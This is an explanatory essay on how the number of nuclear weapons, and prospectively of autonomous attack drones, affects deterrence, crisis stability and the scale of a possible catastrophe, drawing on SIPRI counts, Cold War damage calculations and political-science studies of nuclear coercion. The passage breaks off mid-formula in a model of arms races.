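# How the scale of weapon stockpiles changes strategic risk

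## Weapon numbers, strategic stability and catastrophic risk defined

The number of weapons that states hold affects both how likely they are to fight and how many people a war would kill, though neither effect is necessarily proportional to the number. An enemy who knows where ten nuclear warheads are might destroy all ten on the ground, so their owner cannot count on retaliating. Ten thousand warheads, spread over silos, submarines and airfields, are far harder to destroy in one attack, so a rival has to expect retaliation. They are also enough to strike most of an enemy's cities and bases, with consequences that may reach countries outside the war. A large enough increase can therefore change what states dare to do as well as the damage they can cause. Whether the same is true of armed drones is now a question, because they are cheap and factories can make them in very large numbers.

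The Soviet nuclear stockpile grew more than a thousandfold between 1951 and 1986, from about 25 weapons (Colby and Gerson 2013, *Strategic Stability*) to about 40,000 (an estimate cited in Caughley 2025, *Racing Towards Risk*). American officials disagreed beforehand about what such growth would mean. In October 1953 President Eisenhower's National Security Council foresaw a stage of "atomic plenty" in which each side could do critical damage to the other and neither could prevent retaliation. It thought this might produce a stalemate, with both sides reluctant to start a general war, unless Soviet leaders came to believe that a surprise attack could destroy the American capacity to retaliate. In 1955 a scientific panel under James Killian, the president of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, expected much the same stage to arrive in the mid-1960s, but called it a period of instability,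 "fraught with danger", and urged the government to avoid entering it for as long as possible. Later strategists saw the same condition as the mark of a stable balance.

### What a count of weapons includes

Nuclear weapons can be counted in several ways. The widest count, the total inventory, includes every intact warhead, even retired ones awaiting dismantling. *World nuclear forces* (Kristensen and Korda, 2026), a chapter of the yearbook of the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI), puts it at 12,187 in January 2026. The military stockpile excludes retired warheads and covers the roughly 9,745 that armed forces held for potential use. Of these, 4,012 were deployed on missiles or at bases with operational forces. Between 2,100 and 2,200 of the deployed warheads, nearly all of them Russian or American, were on high alert on ballistic missiles. *Global nuclear weapons inventories,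 1945–2013* (Kristensen and Norris, 2013) describes American and Russian missiles on alert as able to launch 5 to 15 minutes after an order.

The SIPRI estimates by country are as follows.

| State | Deployed | In storage | Military stockpile | Retired | Total inventory |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 1,796 | 2,604 | 4,400 | 1,020 | 5,420 |
| United States | 1,770 | 1,930 | 3,700 | 1,342 | 5,042 |
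| China | 34 | 586 | 620 | – | 620 |
| France | 280 | 10 | 290 | 80 | 370 |
| United Kingdom | 120 | 105 | 225 | – | 225 |
| India | 12 | 178 | 190 | – | 190 |
| Pakistan | – | 170 | 170 | – | 170 |
| Israel | – | 90 | 90 | – | 90 |
| North Korea | – | 60 | 60 | – | 60 |
| World | 4,012 | 5,733 | 9,745 | 2,442 | 12,187 |

The choice of column can reverse a comparison. China, whose arsenal is growing, has twice the French stockpile but about an eighth as many deployed warheads. Trends can also differ between columns. Between January 2025 and January 2026 the world's total inventory fell by about 50 warheads while the military stockpile rose by about 130, because Russia and the United States kept dismantling old warheads while other weapons entered service and SIPRI raised its estimate for Russia. SIPRI's *Increasing focus on nuclear weapons amid heightened escalation risks* (2026) forecast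 that the total would probably start to rise too in the coming years. All these figures are estimates, and they have become harder to check since New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026.

Deterrence depends most on the number of weapons a state could still deliver after an enemy had attacked its arsenal. That number appears in no table, and it depends on the attack as much as on the arsenal. In the 1950s Albert Wohlstetter, an analyst at the RAND Corporation, studied how vulnerable American B-47 bombers would be after moving to overseas bases in preparation for war. The Air Force parked them close together, near their fuel tanks and repair shops. He calculated that 120 Soviet bombs of 40 kilotons each could destroy 75 to 85 percent of them. At that rate, a commander with 100 bombers at such bases would have 15 to 25 left to retaliate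 with.

Today's numbers are low by Cold War standards. *Status of World Nuclear Forces* (Kristensen, Korda and colleagues, 2025) puts the global peak at about 70,300 warheads in 1986, nearly six times the present total inventory. The American arsenal peaked earlier, at about 31,000 in 1967. Kristensen and Norris estimate that nuclear-armed states have built more than 125,000 warheads since 1945, with the United States and the Soviet Union or Russia accounting for 97 percent of them.

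Warheads vary widely in destructive power. The American stockpile includes submarine warheads of 8 and 455 kilotons, and each counts as one. Kristensen, Korda and their colleagues warn against comparing today's totals with those of the 1950s because the forces that would deliver the weapons are now vastly more capable.

### Strategic stability and its parts

Governments use "strategic stability" loosely. Acton (2013), in *Reclaiming Strategic Stability*, reports three senses distinguished by Edward Warner, an American arms-control negotiator. The broadest is a peaceful international order, and the next is the absence of armed conflict between nuclear-armed states. The narrowest is the absence of incentives to use nuclear weapons first or to build up a nuclear force. PIR Center's *Stability by Any Other Name* (2025) takes the narrow sense as its baseline, also crediting it to Warner, and describes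 it as close to a June 1990 joint statement by Moscow and Washington. According to Troitskiy (2021), the two governments promised in that statement to seek agreements that would "remove incentives for a nuclear first strike". The narrow sense suits a question about numbers because an arsenal's size directly affects both incentives, but only distantly affects whether states live in harmony.

Crisis stability is the half of strategic stability that concerns first use. The economist Thomas Schelling worked out the theory in 1960. If each side's weapons can destroy the other's, striking first brings a real advantage, and each side knows that the other knows it. Schelling called the result a "reciprocal fear of surprise attack". The American bombers of the 1950s are an example of a lack of crisis stability. Because they were vulnerable, they gave the Soviet Union a reason to strike early and Eisenhower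 a reason to launch on the first warning. He remarked that bombers in the air could be recalled, but a force left on the ground "might never get off".

Arms-race stability, which concerns the incentive to build more weapons, was missing in 1962. Early that year the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, learned that the United States had examined a plan for a first strike during the Berlin crisis of the previous summer. Acton thinks the resulting fear was one reason Khrushchev sent missiles to Cuba and authorised a large build-up of long-range forces. He regards the two kinds of instability as one phenomenon on different timescales, since a state that fears for its weapons may fire them within minutes, disperse them within days or build more over years.

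Acton would narrow the definition further, to cases where a state strikes because it fears the enemy is about to. If a state fired a nuclear weapon to halt an invading army, Warner's definition would count this as evidence of instability, but Acton's would not. The wider definition is more useful here because weapon numbers may give a state reasons to strike other than fear, such as confidence that it would win.

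A second-strike force is the part of an arsenal that a state could still deliver after absorbing an enemy's first strike. In 2013, Britain had about 225 warheads and kept one submarine on patrol with up to 48 of them. If an attack had destroyed everything in port and in storage, the warheads on that submarine would have been its second-strike force. A counterforce attack targets the enemy's weapons, as in Wohlstetter's calculation about the bombers, while a countervalue attack targets cities and the economy, as at Hiroshima and Nagasaki.

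The choice between these targets goes back to two books published in 1946. Bernard Brodie thought the atomic bomb was chiefly a threat to cities and saw little use in a surprise attack if the enemy could reply in kind. William Borden expected a "war-between-the-bases" that would be won by whichever side destroyed the other's atomic forces. The choice affects how many weapons a state needs. If it means only to threaten cities, it needs enough weapons for those cities, but if it means to destroy an enemy's weapons, it needs more whenever the enemy builds more.

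### When a catastrophe is global

A global catastrophic risk is the risk of an event that kills on a very large scale across several regions of the world. Definitions differ on how many deaths are required. In an early and influential definition, Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković wrote that an event with 10,000 deaths might not qualify, while one with 10 million deaths or 10 trillion dollars of economic loss would, even if some region escaped unharmed. *Military Artificial Intelligence as a Contributor to Global Catastrophic Risk* (Maas, Lucero-Matteucci and Cooke, 2023) requires at least one million deaths, within a span of minutes to several years, across at least several regions.

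The difference between these definitions hardly matters for an all-out nuclear war, but it does for smaller wars and new weapons. An attack that killed three million people in a single country would not be a global catastrophe under Maas and colleagues' definition, because it stayed in one region, and Bostrom and Ćirković's wording is too loose to tell whether it would be one. If the same number died on three continents, the attack would meet Maas and colleagues' definition. A claim that some weapon "could cause a global catastrophe" therefore needs a stated threshold.

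### Splitting risk into chance and harm

Because numbers affect both the likelihood of a disaster and its size, it helps to write the risk as a product. Let N be the number of weapons on each side, P(N) the chance that war or accident leads to their use within some period, and H(N) the deaths to expect if it does. The expected number of deaths is then

R(N) = P(N) × H(N).

Most arguments for large arsenals hold that they lower P, because neither side should want to start a war if each is sure of retaliation. Most arguments against them concern H, though some critics hold that larger numbers also raise P. Caughley's routes from an arms race to nuclear use include pre-emption by a state that fears a rival will soon overtake it, provocation by the build-up itself, and accidental detonation. He concedes that nuclear arms races have not, so far, led inexorably to nuclear war.

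Invented numbers show why the sign of the total effect is hard to guess.

| Case | Weapons per side | Chance of use in a decade | Deaths if used | Expected deaths |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small arsenals | 10 | 10% | 1 million | 100,000 |
| Large arsenals, some deterrent gain | 1,000 | 1% | 50 million | 500,000 |
| Large arsenals, strong deterrent gain | 1,000 | 0.1% | 50 million | 50,000 |

In both cases with large arsenals, war is less likely than with small ones but would kill fifty times as many people. Expected deaths rise fivefold when the chance of war falls tenfold, and halve when it falls a hundredfold. They stay the same if the chance falls fiftyfold, to 0.2 percent. In general, if P is proportional to N⁻ᵃ and H to Nᵇ, then R is proportional to Nᵇ⁻ᵃ, and adding weapons reduces R only if a is larger than b. Nobody has measured the exponent a for nuclear weapons, and the absence of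 a nuclear war since 1945 does not determine it, because a chance of 1 percent per decade and one of 0.1 percent would both very probably have produced that record.

Average deaths also don't show the chance of a global catastrophe. Suppose the million deaths with small arsenals all fall in one region. The chance of a global catastrophe, as Maas and colleagues define it, is then zero. If the 50 million deaths in the other cases are spread over several regions, large arsenals raise that chance to 0.1 or 1 percent, even where they halve the expected deaths. Someone who cares most about avoiding the worst outcomes could reasonably prefer small arsenals, even if someone else prefers large ones based on the same figures.

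A single N is also a simplification. Retaliation depends on the weapons that survive an attack, harm depends on the weapons that reach their targets and on their yield, and the danger of a hasty launch depends on the weapons that are on alert. A government can strengthen its second-strike force without enlarging its stockpile by moving warheads from vulnerable bombers to submarines. P also depends on more than weapons. Acton stresses that the main causes of war are political, and that the state of the arsenals matters once relations are already close to breaking down.

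### Why drones and warheads scale differently

An autonomous drone fleet is a large number of uncrewed vehicles that can select and attack targets without a human choosing each one. It is a swarm if the vehicles coordinate. Existing forces are far from operating such fleets at scale. Human pilots still steer most small attack drones by radio or fibre-optic cable, and software takes over at most the last part of the flight. According to a Wall Street Journal report cited by The Cipher Brief, Ukrainian units had used swarms more than 100 times, with three to eight drones in each. Small Wars Journal (2026) describes a reported Ukrainian test in which drones had authority to select and kill targets without human oversight. The claim comes from a drone developer, and Kyiv has not confirmed it.

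Counting drones is even less informative than counting warheads. The word "drone" covers everything from a 33-gram reconnaissance aircraft to one weighing more than 14.5 tonnes (French Senate, 2026). The small attack drones now common in Ukraine usually carry about a kilogram of explosive, according to Choussat (2026), a researcher at the Center for AI Safety. A common American submarine warhead has a yield of 90 kilotons, or 90 million kilograms of TNT, so matching its explosive energy would take about 90 million such drones. That ratio overstates the gap in deaths, because much of a nuclear explosion's energy falls on empty ground, while a drone can fly to a person and, by Choussat's estimate, needs only about 20 grams of explosive to kill at several metres. Even so, causing harm on a nuclear scale would take far more drones than warheads.

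Simple attack drones are much cheaper and easier to make than nuclear weapons. One costs around $500 and uses parts that consumer electronics firms also buy. A nuclear warhead needs plutonium or highly enriched uranium, which few states can make, and a missile or an aircraft to carry it.

Defences also affect the two weapons differently. Choussat reports that 75 percent of some types of drone never reach their targets because of jamming, nets, guns and interceptors, although he doubts that such measures could cover a whole city. A defence that stops 90 percent of 1,000 warheads still allows 100 nuclear explosions, enough to ruin a country, while the same success rate against 1,000 small drones lets through 100, each carrying about a kilogram of explosive. The attacker can respond by sending ten or a hundred times as many drones, if it can build, transport and launch them. Maas and colleagues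 judged in 2023 that autonomous weapons were unlikely to cause a global catastrophe in the near term, based on production capacity and cost, both of which can change much faster than the destructive power of a single drone.

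## How many nuclear weapons are enough to deter

Minimum deterrence, also known as finite deterrence, is the view that a state needs only enough nuclear weapons to make attacking it plainly not worth the cost. The argument has four steps:

1. To deter an attack, a state has only to threaten damage that the attacker would find unacceptable.
2. A modest number of warheads would do that much damage if they reached the attacker's cities.
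3. Further warheads would add little to the damage.
4. A larger stockpile therefore buys nothing.

Several senior American officers during the Cold War thought a few hundred nuclear weapons would be enough. Admiral Arleigh Burke, the head of the US Navy, believed that 232 warheads could destroy the Soviet Union, according to Brookings' *How Much Was Enough*, a collection of official estimates from 1957 onwards. In 1960 General Maxwell Taylor put the requirement at "a few hundred" missiles. In 1967 the American stockpile reached about 31,000 warheads.

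Estimates as low as Burke's assume countervalue targeting. Leitenberg (2026) points out in *US Counterforce Nuclear Weapon Capabilities* that the list of countervalue targets barely changes. The National Institute for Public Policy (2023), an American think tank, describes the choice between countervalue and counterforce as a fundamental divide in the debate over "how much is enough".

### The Pentagon's damage curve

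Robert McNamara, the US defense secretary from 1961 to 1968, tried to calculate how large a force deterrence required. He wanted one that could survive a Soviet first strike and still destroy a set share of the Soviet population and economy, a capability he called "assured destruction". Alain Enthoven and K. Wayne Smith, who had worked in his Systems Analysis Office, later published the calculations in *How Much Is Enough?* (1971). They assumed a Soviet population of 247 million and counted only warheads that reached their targets, each with a yield of one megaton. The last column, derived from their figures, gives the extra deaths for each additional hundred warheads.

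| Warheads delivered | Deaths (millions) | Share of population | Industry destroyed | Extra deaths per additional 100 (millions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 37 | 15% | 59% | 37 |
| 200 | 52 | 21% | 72% | 15 |
| 400 | 74 | 30% | 76% | 11 |
| 800 | 96 | 39% | 77% | 5.5 |
| 1,200 | 109 | 44% | 77% | 3.3 |
| 1,600 | 116 | 47% | 77% | 1.8 |

Damage saturation, the levelling-off shown in this table, comes early for industry. The first hundred warheads destroy 59 percent of capacity, the second hundred add 13 percentage points, and all those after the four-hundredth together add one. Deaths level off much more slowly. Going from 400 warheads to 1,600 kills another 42 million people, which is more than the first hundred kill. The claim that further warheads add little is therefore right about industrial damage, but it is right about deaths only if they are counted per warhead, or if one assumes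 that a government willing to lose 74 million citizens would not be deterred by the prospect of losing 116 million.

McNamara's department set the requirement for deterrence at destroying 20 to 25 percent of the Soviet population and 50 percent of industry, according to an *Editorial Note* by the Office of the Historian at the US State Department. About 200 delivered warheads would have met the lower figure. Enthoven and Smith acknowledged that the requirement was the secretary's judgement, which the president, Congress and apparently the public had accepted. The requirement also varied. In *Deterrence via Intentional Civilian Targeting*, Payne (2023), a critic of threatening cities, quotes one version of 30 percent of the population, half of industry and 150 cities, and another of 25 percent of the population and more than two-thirds of industry. Raising the share of the population from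 21 to 30 percent doubles the number of warheads required. In a memorandum published by the National Security Archive, Pentagon officials admitted that they could not say precisely how much destruction deterrence required.

The death estimates were also inexact. The congressional Office of Technology Assessment reported estimates that a large attack would kill 20 to 40 percent of the Soviet population, a gap about as wide as the one between the table's rows for 200 and 800 warheads. Its report, *The Effects of Nuclear War*, also mentions a study in which as many people might be injured as killed. Enthoven and Smith's table leaves out injuries and any climate or famine effects beyond Soviet borders.

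Most modern warheads would count for much less than one in this table. The area that a blast flattens grows roughly with the two-thirds power of the yield, so analysts convert arsenals into equivalent megatons:

EMT = n × Y^(2/3),

where n is the number of warheads and Y the yield of each in megatons. A 90-kiloton submarine warhead comes to 0.2 equivalent megatons. McNamara at one point took 400 equivalent megatons as enough, and delivering that much would take about 2,000 such warheads, more than the 1,770 of all types that the United States now has deployed. The conversion exaggerates the shortfall somewhat, because a small warhead may be enough to ruin a small city.

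American war plans in the early 1960s went well past any of these thresholds. The National Security Archive describes estimates that the bombers and missiles on alert would have caused about 80 million Soviet casualties, 37 percent of the population, and that the full force would have killed about 108 million.

### How much damage is unacceptable

Analysts at the RAND Corporation objected to minimum deterrence before McNamara made his calculation. RAND's *Objectives of the United States Military Posture* argues that a potential attacker compares the danger of striking with the danger of waiting, and that waiting may look very dangerous in a crisis. Participants in the debate often assumed that the threat of killing 10 million Russians was enough to deter an attack. But suppose, using invented numbers, that Soviet leaders expected to lose 10 million people if they struck first, and saw a 20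 percent chance that the United States would otherwise attack and kill 100 million. Waiting would then mean 20 million expected deaths, so they might strike even though they found 10 million deaths appalling.

In general, a threat to kill D people deters such a leader only if

D > q × L,

where q is the chance of being attacked while waiting and L is the number of deaths that attack would cause. Minimum deterrence works easily when q is close to zero, as it usually is in peacetime. RAND's objection is a reason to want a larger D, and so more surviving weapons, for the worst moments of a crisis. But more weapons do not always help. If the new ones can also destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, Soviet leaders may raise their estimate of q, and the build-up could cancel its own effect.

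### Protecting allies and limiting damage

The United States also wanted its nuclear weapons to deter attacks on its allies, a policy called extended deterrence. A threat to use nuclear weapons on behalf of an ally is less credible than a threat to retaliate for the destruction of one's own cities, because a president who answered an invasion of West Germany with nuclear weapons would be inviting an attack on New York. In the 1950s the American lead was so large that a first strike had a reasonable chance of disarming the Soviet Union, which made the threat more credible. Soviet parity ended that prospect during the 1960s. The United States responded by strengthening conventional forces in allied countries, planning limited nuclear strikes, and adding thousands of more accurate warheads for attacking Soviet forces.

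The argument for minimum deterrence concerns attacks on the state that owns the weapons, so it doesn't cover attacks on that state's allies. Deterring those attacks may not require more warheads. Troops on an ally's territory make an invasion harder and an American response more likely, without threatening the other side's missiles.

No fixed number of warheads is enough for damage limitation, which means reducing one's own losses by destroying enemy weapons before they can be used, or by intercepting them. McNamara kept it as a second aim alongside assured destruction. The Department of Defense's *Philosophy of the Secretary of Defense on Nuclear War* records that he wanted a force that could also destroy the enemy's capability to wage war "so as to limit damage to this country".

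Damage saturation makes it very hard to limit deaths by destroying part of a large arsenal in advance. Suppose American cities had the same damage curve as Soviet ones, and the Soviet Union could deliver 1,600 one-megaton warheads. Destroying half of them in advance would lower American deaths from 116 million to 96 million. To bring deaths down to 37 million, the United States would have to destroy 1,500 of the 1,600. Destroying a warhead saves more lives when few remain. Saving 20 million lives would still be an enormous good if war came, which is why damage limitation has always had supporters.

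The prospects for limiting damage in a nuclear war worsened as Soviet forces grew. The declassified study *Counterforce and Damage Limiting Capability in Central War 1970*, from the Department of Defense's files, concluded that even much larger American missile forces would do poorly against hardened and dispersed targets. By the late 1960s, officials estimated in a paper held by the National Security Archive that Soviet retaliation could kill 80 to 100 million Americans and do two to four times more damage than in early 1965.

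### Whether superiority wins crises

A larger arsenal would also be useful if it helped a state get its way without fighting. Two articles in the January 2013 issue of the journal *International Organization* reached opposite conclusions about whether it does.

Kroenig (2013), in *Nuclear Superiority and the Balance of Resolve*, began from the theory of brinkmanship, in which two states in a crisis keep raising the shared risk of nuclear war until one gives way. In a simple version, a state holds out as long as

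p × C < S,

where p is the risk of war, C what the war would cost it and S the value it places on winning the dispute. A state that would suffer less in the war can tolerate a higher p. The damage curve gives some idea of how large this advantage could be. If one side would lose 74 million people and the other 116 million, and both wanted the prize equally, the better-armed side could tolerate about 1.6 times as much risk. To get there it would have to deliver four times as many warheads as its opponent.

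Kroenig tested the theory on 52 crisis "dyads", pairings of a nuclear-armed state with a nuclear-armed opponent. The state with the larger arsenal was more likely to win, even after he controlled for conventional military strength and for how states get into nuclear crises. He found weaker support for the idea that the side with more at stake tends to win.

In *Crisis Bargaining and Nuclear Blackmail*, Sechser and Fuhrmann (2013) studied compellence, the use of threats to make another state change what it is doing. They expected nuclear weapons to help little with this. A nuclear strike cannot seize a disputed province intact or free hostages, and a challenger rarely cares enough about a demand to make a nuclear threat credible.

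Their data covered 210 threats made between 1918 and 2001. Some threats had several challengers, which gave 242 pairs of challenger and target, and in 49 of these the challenger had nuclear weapons. A threat succeeded only if the target met all the demands and the challenger used no force. *Standoffs*, a chapter of their later book on the subject, reports a success rate of 20 percent for nuclear-armed challengers and 32 percent for the rest. Against targets without nuclear weapons, nuclear-armed challengers succeeded 16 percent of the time. After controlling for conventional power, the stakes and other factors, they found no statistically significant difference between nuclear and non-nuclear challengers. They also tested the number of warheads, the ratio between the two arsenals and the difference between them, and none predicted success.

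The studies disagree partly because they count different things. Kroenig compared nuclear states with each other, and said in an online debate with his critics that he was interested in high-stakes confrontations like the Cuban missile crisis. Most of Sechser and Fuhrmann's challengers had no nuclear weapons, and many of their disputes were minor. The studies also define success differently. A state can win a crisis by standing firm or by using force, but neither counts as successful compellence.

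Sechser and Fuhrmann think Kroenig's source, the International Crisis Behavior data set, is unsuitable for the question. About 85 percent of its crisis observations contain no coercive threat. In 1964, for example, Belgian paratroopers flew in American aircraft to rescue hostages in the Congo, and the Soviet Union denounced the operation. The data set records this as an American victory and a Soviet defeat, although Washington had demanded nothing from Moscow.

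Sechser and Fuhrmann's own data have the opposite weakness, because the challenger's nuclear weapons may have mattered little in most of the 210 cases. In H-Diplo/ISSF's *Roundtable XI-15*, a set of reviews of their book, the political scientist Dan Reiter pointed out that the record contains only 19 overt nuclear threats. Sechser and Fuhrmann argue that nuclear brinkmanship rarely succeeds, but acknowledge that it seemed to influence events in two important cases.

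Both studies also face a selection problem. States decide whether to enter a crisis partly based on the nuclear balance. A weak state that expects to lose may concede before anyone makes a threat, so the case never enters the data. In *Compelling with the Bomb*, Downes and Glaser (2024) argue that the states still in a crisis as it escalates will therefore tend to be similar in commitment and capability, so the balance that shaped their decision to enter can no longer predict who wins. They expect some threats to succeed and others to fail, depending on what each side learns about the other's interests during the crisis. Downes and Glaser (2026) repeat the criticism of both camps in *Revisiting the Effectiveness of Nuclear Compellent Threats*. Kroenig used statistical corrections for selection, as did Sechser and Fuhrmann, but such corrections depend on modelling decisions by states that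 nobody observed directly.

Later work does not support a strong case for superiority. *Nuclear balance and the initiation of nuclear crises* examined who starts nuclear crises and was sceptical that superiority matters. *Survivability Not Superiority*, by Higgins, Huff and Strezhnev, re-examined Kroenig's question and stressed the ability to survive an attack over the size of the arsenal. *How to Think About Nuclear Crises* (2019) suggests that results conflict because different crises work in different ways, so the answer depends on which cases a researcher picks. Superiority may well have given some states a modest edge in a few dangerous confrontations. But the statistics are a weak basis for either buying thousands of warheads or declaring superiority worthless, since one study has 52 dyads and the other has ten successful nuclear-armed challengers.

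### Three small arsenals

Britain, France and China have relied for decades on forces that would fail McNamara's test. The 48 warheads on a British patrol submarine, at about 100 kilotons each, total about 10 equivalent megatons, a tenth of the smallest attack in Enthoven and Smith's table. France's 280 deployed warheads would total about 60 equivalent megatons at the same yield, if every one reached its target. For much of the 1980s and 1990s, China had only about twenty missiles that could reach the continental United States. Their warheads, at four to five megatons each, totaled between 50 and 60 equivalent megatons.

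Nobody has invaded the homeland of Britain, France or China since it acquired nuclear weapons. For Britain and France, this is weak evidence that their own weapons deterred an invasion, because the United States was also committed to defending them. China is a better test, as it had no nuclear-armed protector after its break with Moscow. In 1969, five years after China's first nuclear test, Chinese and Soviet troops fought over Zhenbao, an island in a border river. China had at most a few dozen warheads and the Soviet Union roughly 10,000. Sechser and Fuhrmann list two Soviet demands from that year, that China withdraw from the island and that it negotiate over the border. China refused the first and agreed to the second after minor combat. The Soviet Union therefore gained little beyond talks despite its far larger arsenal, though the size of China's army and territory must also have discouraged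 a larger war.

Britain's small nuclear arsenal did not deter Argentina from seizing the Falkland Islands in 1982 or persuade it to accept a British demand to leave. More warheads probably would not have helped. Britain, France and the United States jointly threatened the Bosnian Serbs in 1993 and Serbia in 1998, and both threats failed by Sechser and Fuhrmann's standard, even though the United States had thousands of warheads.

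China's recent expansion is harder to reconcile with minimum deterrence. It had about 250 warheads in 2013 and has 620 now. If the smaller force was enough, China has wasted a lot of money. Chinese leaders may have concluded that better American missiles, surveillance and defences mean they need more warheads to be sure of delivering a few, which would be consistent with minimum deterrence. They may instead want parity for the influence they expect it to bring, in which case they reject the claim that larger stockpiles bring no benefit. Caughley reports that American intelligence agencies expect China to try to rival the Russian and American arsenals within a decade, and that China strenuously denies it.

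### Delivered and owned

The case for minimum deterrence is strongest when it counts only the warheads that reach their targets. A few hundred megaton-class explosions would have wrecked the Soviet Union as a functioning society, and the British and French governments have been content to threaten much less. But a government has to buy its weapons before it knows how many will survive an attack, work properly and get past defences. Burke's 232 warheads would have fitted on fewer than 15 submarines, yet the estimate allowed for a larger fleet so that enough of them would survive. McNamara's 1967 speech *Mutual Deterrence* compared 400 delivered weapons with the more than 2,200 carried by the American alert forces alone.

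Wohlstetter warned in *The Delicate Balance of Terror* that the requirements for deterrence were "stringent", and that people were wrong to think the balance automatic. To deliver 400 warheads, a state needs about 445 if nine in ten would survive and arrive, but 4,000 if only one in ten would. A rival's forces help determine that fraction, so its build-up can raise the number of warheads needed even by a state that wants only to threaten cities.

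## How numbers change what survives a first strike

Simple probability gives a first estimate of how much of an arsenal would survive an attack. Suppose a state has M launchers, such as missile silos, and an enemy fires n warheads at each. Let p be the chance that one warhead destroys its target. A launcher then has a chance of 1 − p of surviving one warhead and (1 − p)ⁿ of surviving all n, provided that the success of one warhead does not affect the success of the others. The expected number of survivors is

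S = M × (1 − p)ⁿ.

If an attacker fires two warheads at each launcher, and each warhead has an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, each launcher has a 4 percent chance of surviving. On average, 16 launchers would survive from a force of 400, and 160 from a force of 4,000. The attacker needs 800 warheads to strike the smaller force this way and 8,000 to strike the larger one, which is about twice as many as all nuclear-armed states together have deployed today. If it had only 800 warheads to use against the larger force and fired one at each of 800 launchers, it could expect to destroy 640 and leave 3,360.

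Leaving only 16 survivors out of the 4,000 launchers would be even harder. The attacker would have to aim three warheads at some launchers and four at others, about 14,500 in all, which is eighteen times as many warheads for ten times as many launchers. Schelling (1980) used the same arithmetic in *The strategy of conflict*, first published in 1960. He supposed that the United States needed 100 surviving missiles to deter an attack and that each Soviet missile had an even chance of destroying an American one. The Soviet Union would then need about 200 missiles to attack a force of 200, about 800 to attack 400 and about 2,400 to attack 800.

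These are averages, and a small force can easily do worse. If two warheads, each with an 80 percent chance of destroying its target, attack each of 20 launchers, there is a 44 percent chance that none survives. China's long-range missile force was once about that size. For 400 launchers, the chance is about one in 12 million, as long as the losses are independent.

### Accuracy and hardening

The kill probability p depends on the warhead's yield and accuracy and on how much blast the target can withstand. Airfields and naval bases are "soft" targets, while missiles in silos are "hard". In Leitenberg's example, strengthening a silo to withstand 2,000 pounds per square inch probably leaves the attacker unable to destroy it without better missiles.

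Warheads have become much more likely to destroy the silos they target. *Deterrence and Arms Control in an Era of Rapid Technological Change* (Press 2023) estimates that two warheads from American Minuteman III missiles had a 79 percent chance of destroying a Russian silo in 1985 and would have about a 96 percent chance now, assuming the silo can withstand 3,000 pounds per square inch. These figures imply that p, the chance that one warhead destroys a silo, rose from about 0.54 to 0.8. If two warheads were aimed at each of 400 silos, 84 silos would have survived in 1985 and 16 would survive today. For 84 to survive today, the defender would need 2,100 silos, each still targeted by two warheads.

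Submarine missiles have improved even more. *Nuclear Deterrence in the Computer Age*, a 2017 Belfer Center policy brief by Keir Lieber and Press, puts the chance of one submarine warhead destroying a hardened silo at about 9 percent in 1985 and 90 percent at the time of writing. An attacker aiming two warheads at each of 200 silos would expect 166 silos to survive at the 1985 rate and 2 at the later rate.

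Better accuracy can also increase n, the number of warheads aimed at each silo. Planners used to aim no more than two missile warheads at a silo, because the explosion of one could wreck the next, an effect known as fratricide. Press argues that this danger is now much smaller. If each warhead has an 80% chance of destroying its silo (p = 0.8), adding a third warhead per silo would cut the survivors of 400 silos from 16 to about 3. Better accuracy also allows smaller warheads. If the typical miss distance halves, a warhead with one-eighth of the yield is just as likely to destroy the silo. An attack with smaller warheads would kill fewer civilians, which might make a government more willing to order it.

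The formula leaves out the defender's option of detecting the attack and firing before the warheads land. *Uncertainty and the Stability of the Armaments Race* (Brito and Intriligator, 1974) models the delay between launch and impact. The more missiles the defender launches during that delay, the more of the attacker's warheads hit empty silos. A state that expects few of its weapons to survive a first strike can therefore protect its ability to retaliate by planning to launch on warning, but it then risks starting a nuclear war over a false alarm.

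### Several warheads on one missile

Many missiles carry several warheads that can each hit a different target. An attacker with 100 missiles carrying ten warheads each can aim two warheads at each of 500 silos. If each warhead has a 0.8 probability of destroying its silo, the attack would destroy 480 silos on average. If each silo held a single-warhead missile, the attacker would have used 100 missiles to destroy 480.

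Missiles with many warheads are also tempting targets. Brito and Intriligator measured this by the number of enemy warheads that one attacking warhead can expect to destroy,

f = p × w,

where w is the number of warheads in each silo. With one warhead per silo and p = 0.8, f is 0.8, so an attacker uses up more warheads than it destroys. With ten warheads per silo, f is 8. Even if the attacker aims two warheads at every silo, it destroys 4.8 for each one it fires.

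Two pairs of rivals with equal numbers of warheads can have very different incentives to strike first. Suppose each side has 1,000 warheads on 100 missiles. The side that strikes first can fire 200 warheads and destroy 96 of the other's missiles, leaving itself 800 warheads against 40. Now suppose each side has 1,000 single-warhead missiles. The same attack would destroy about 160 missiles, leaving the attacker with 800 warheads against 840. A treaty that counted only warheads would treat the two cases alike. *Perfect Deterrence* (Zagare and Kilgour, 2000) recounts that, because multiple warheads reward striking first in this way, many strategists who accepted large arsenals opposed them and, in the early 1980s, favoured a return to single-warhead missiles.

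### The case for larger forces on both sides

In 1961 Schelling and Morton Halperin published *Strategy and Arms Control*, which treated military technology as one of the main causes of a possible war. *Strategic Stability and Its Limits* (Gavin, 2026) quotes their view that both superpowers were "to some extent trapped by our military technology". If the danger comes from the advantage of striking first, arms control should try to remove that advantage, which may not require fewer weapons. In *Reciprocal Measures for Arms Stabilization*, first published in 1960, Schelling (2005) thought it an open question whether the United States should negotiate with its enemies for more arms, fewer arms or different ones. He doubted that the answer would often depend on the number of weapons alone.

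The survivor formula shows why larger stockpiles could be safer. Suppose both sides have only single-warhead missiles, and one fires all of them at the other with p = 0.8, leaving itself none. If each side started with 200, the victim keeps 40, and if each started with 4,000, the victim keeps 800. The same share survives in both cases, but 800 missiles can do far more damage than 40.

Michael Intriligator and Dagobert Brito turned this reasoning into a model of arms races and the outbreak of war. It starts from a missile war between two states, A and B. For state A, the model has two equations:

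- change in missiles = −r_A M_A − r_B c_B f_B M_B
- change in casualties = r_B (1 − c_B) v_B M_B

In this model, each state fires its missiles at rate r, aiming a share c at enemy missiles and the rest at cities. Each missile aimed at enemy missiles destroys f of them, and each one aimed at cities causes v casualties. State A loses missiles by firing them and when State B's attacks destroy them. Under the best strategies, a state switches abruptly from attacking missiles to attacking cities, and from firing at full speed to holding fire.

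The model then assumes that a state attacks if its first strike would leave the enemy unable to inflict unacceptable damage in return. A state deters its enemy if it could absorb a first strike and still inflict such damage. If B attacks with everything at once, a simplified version of the condition for A to deter B is

M_A − f × M_B ≥ D,

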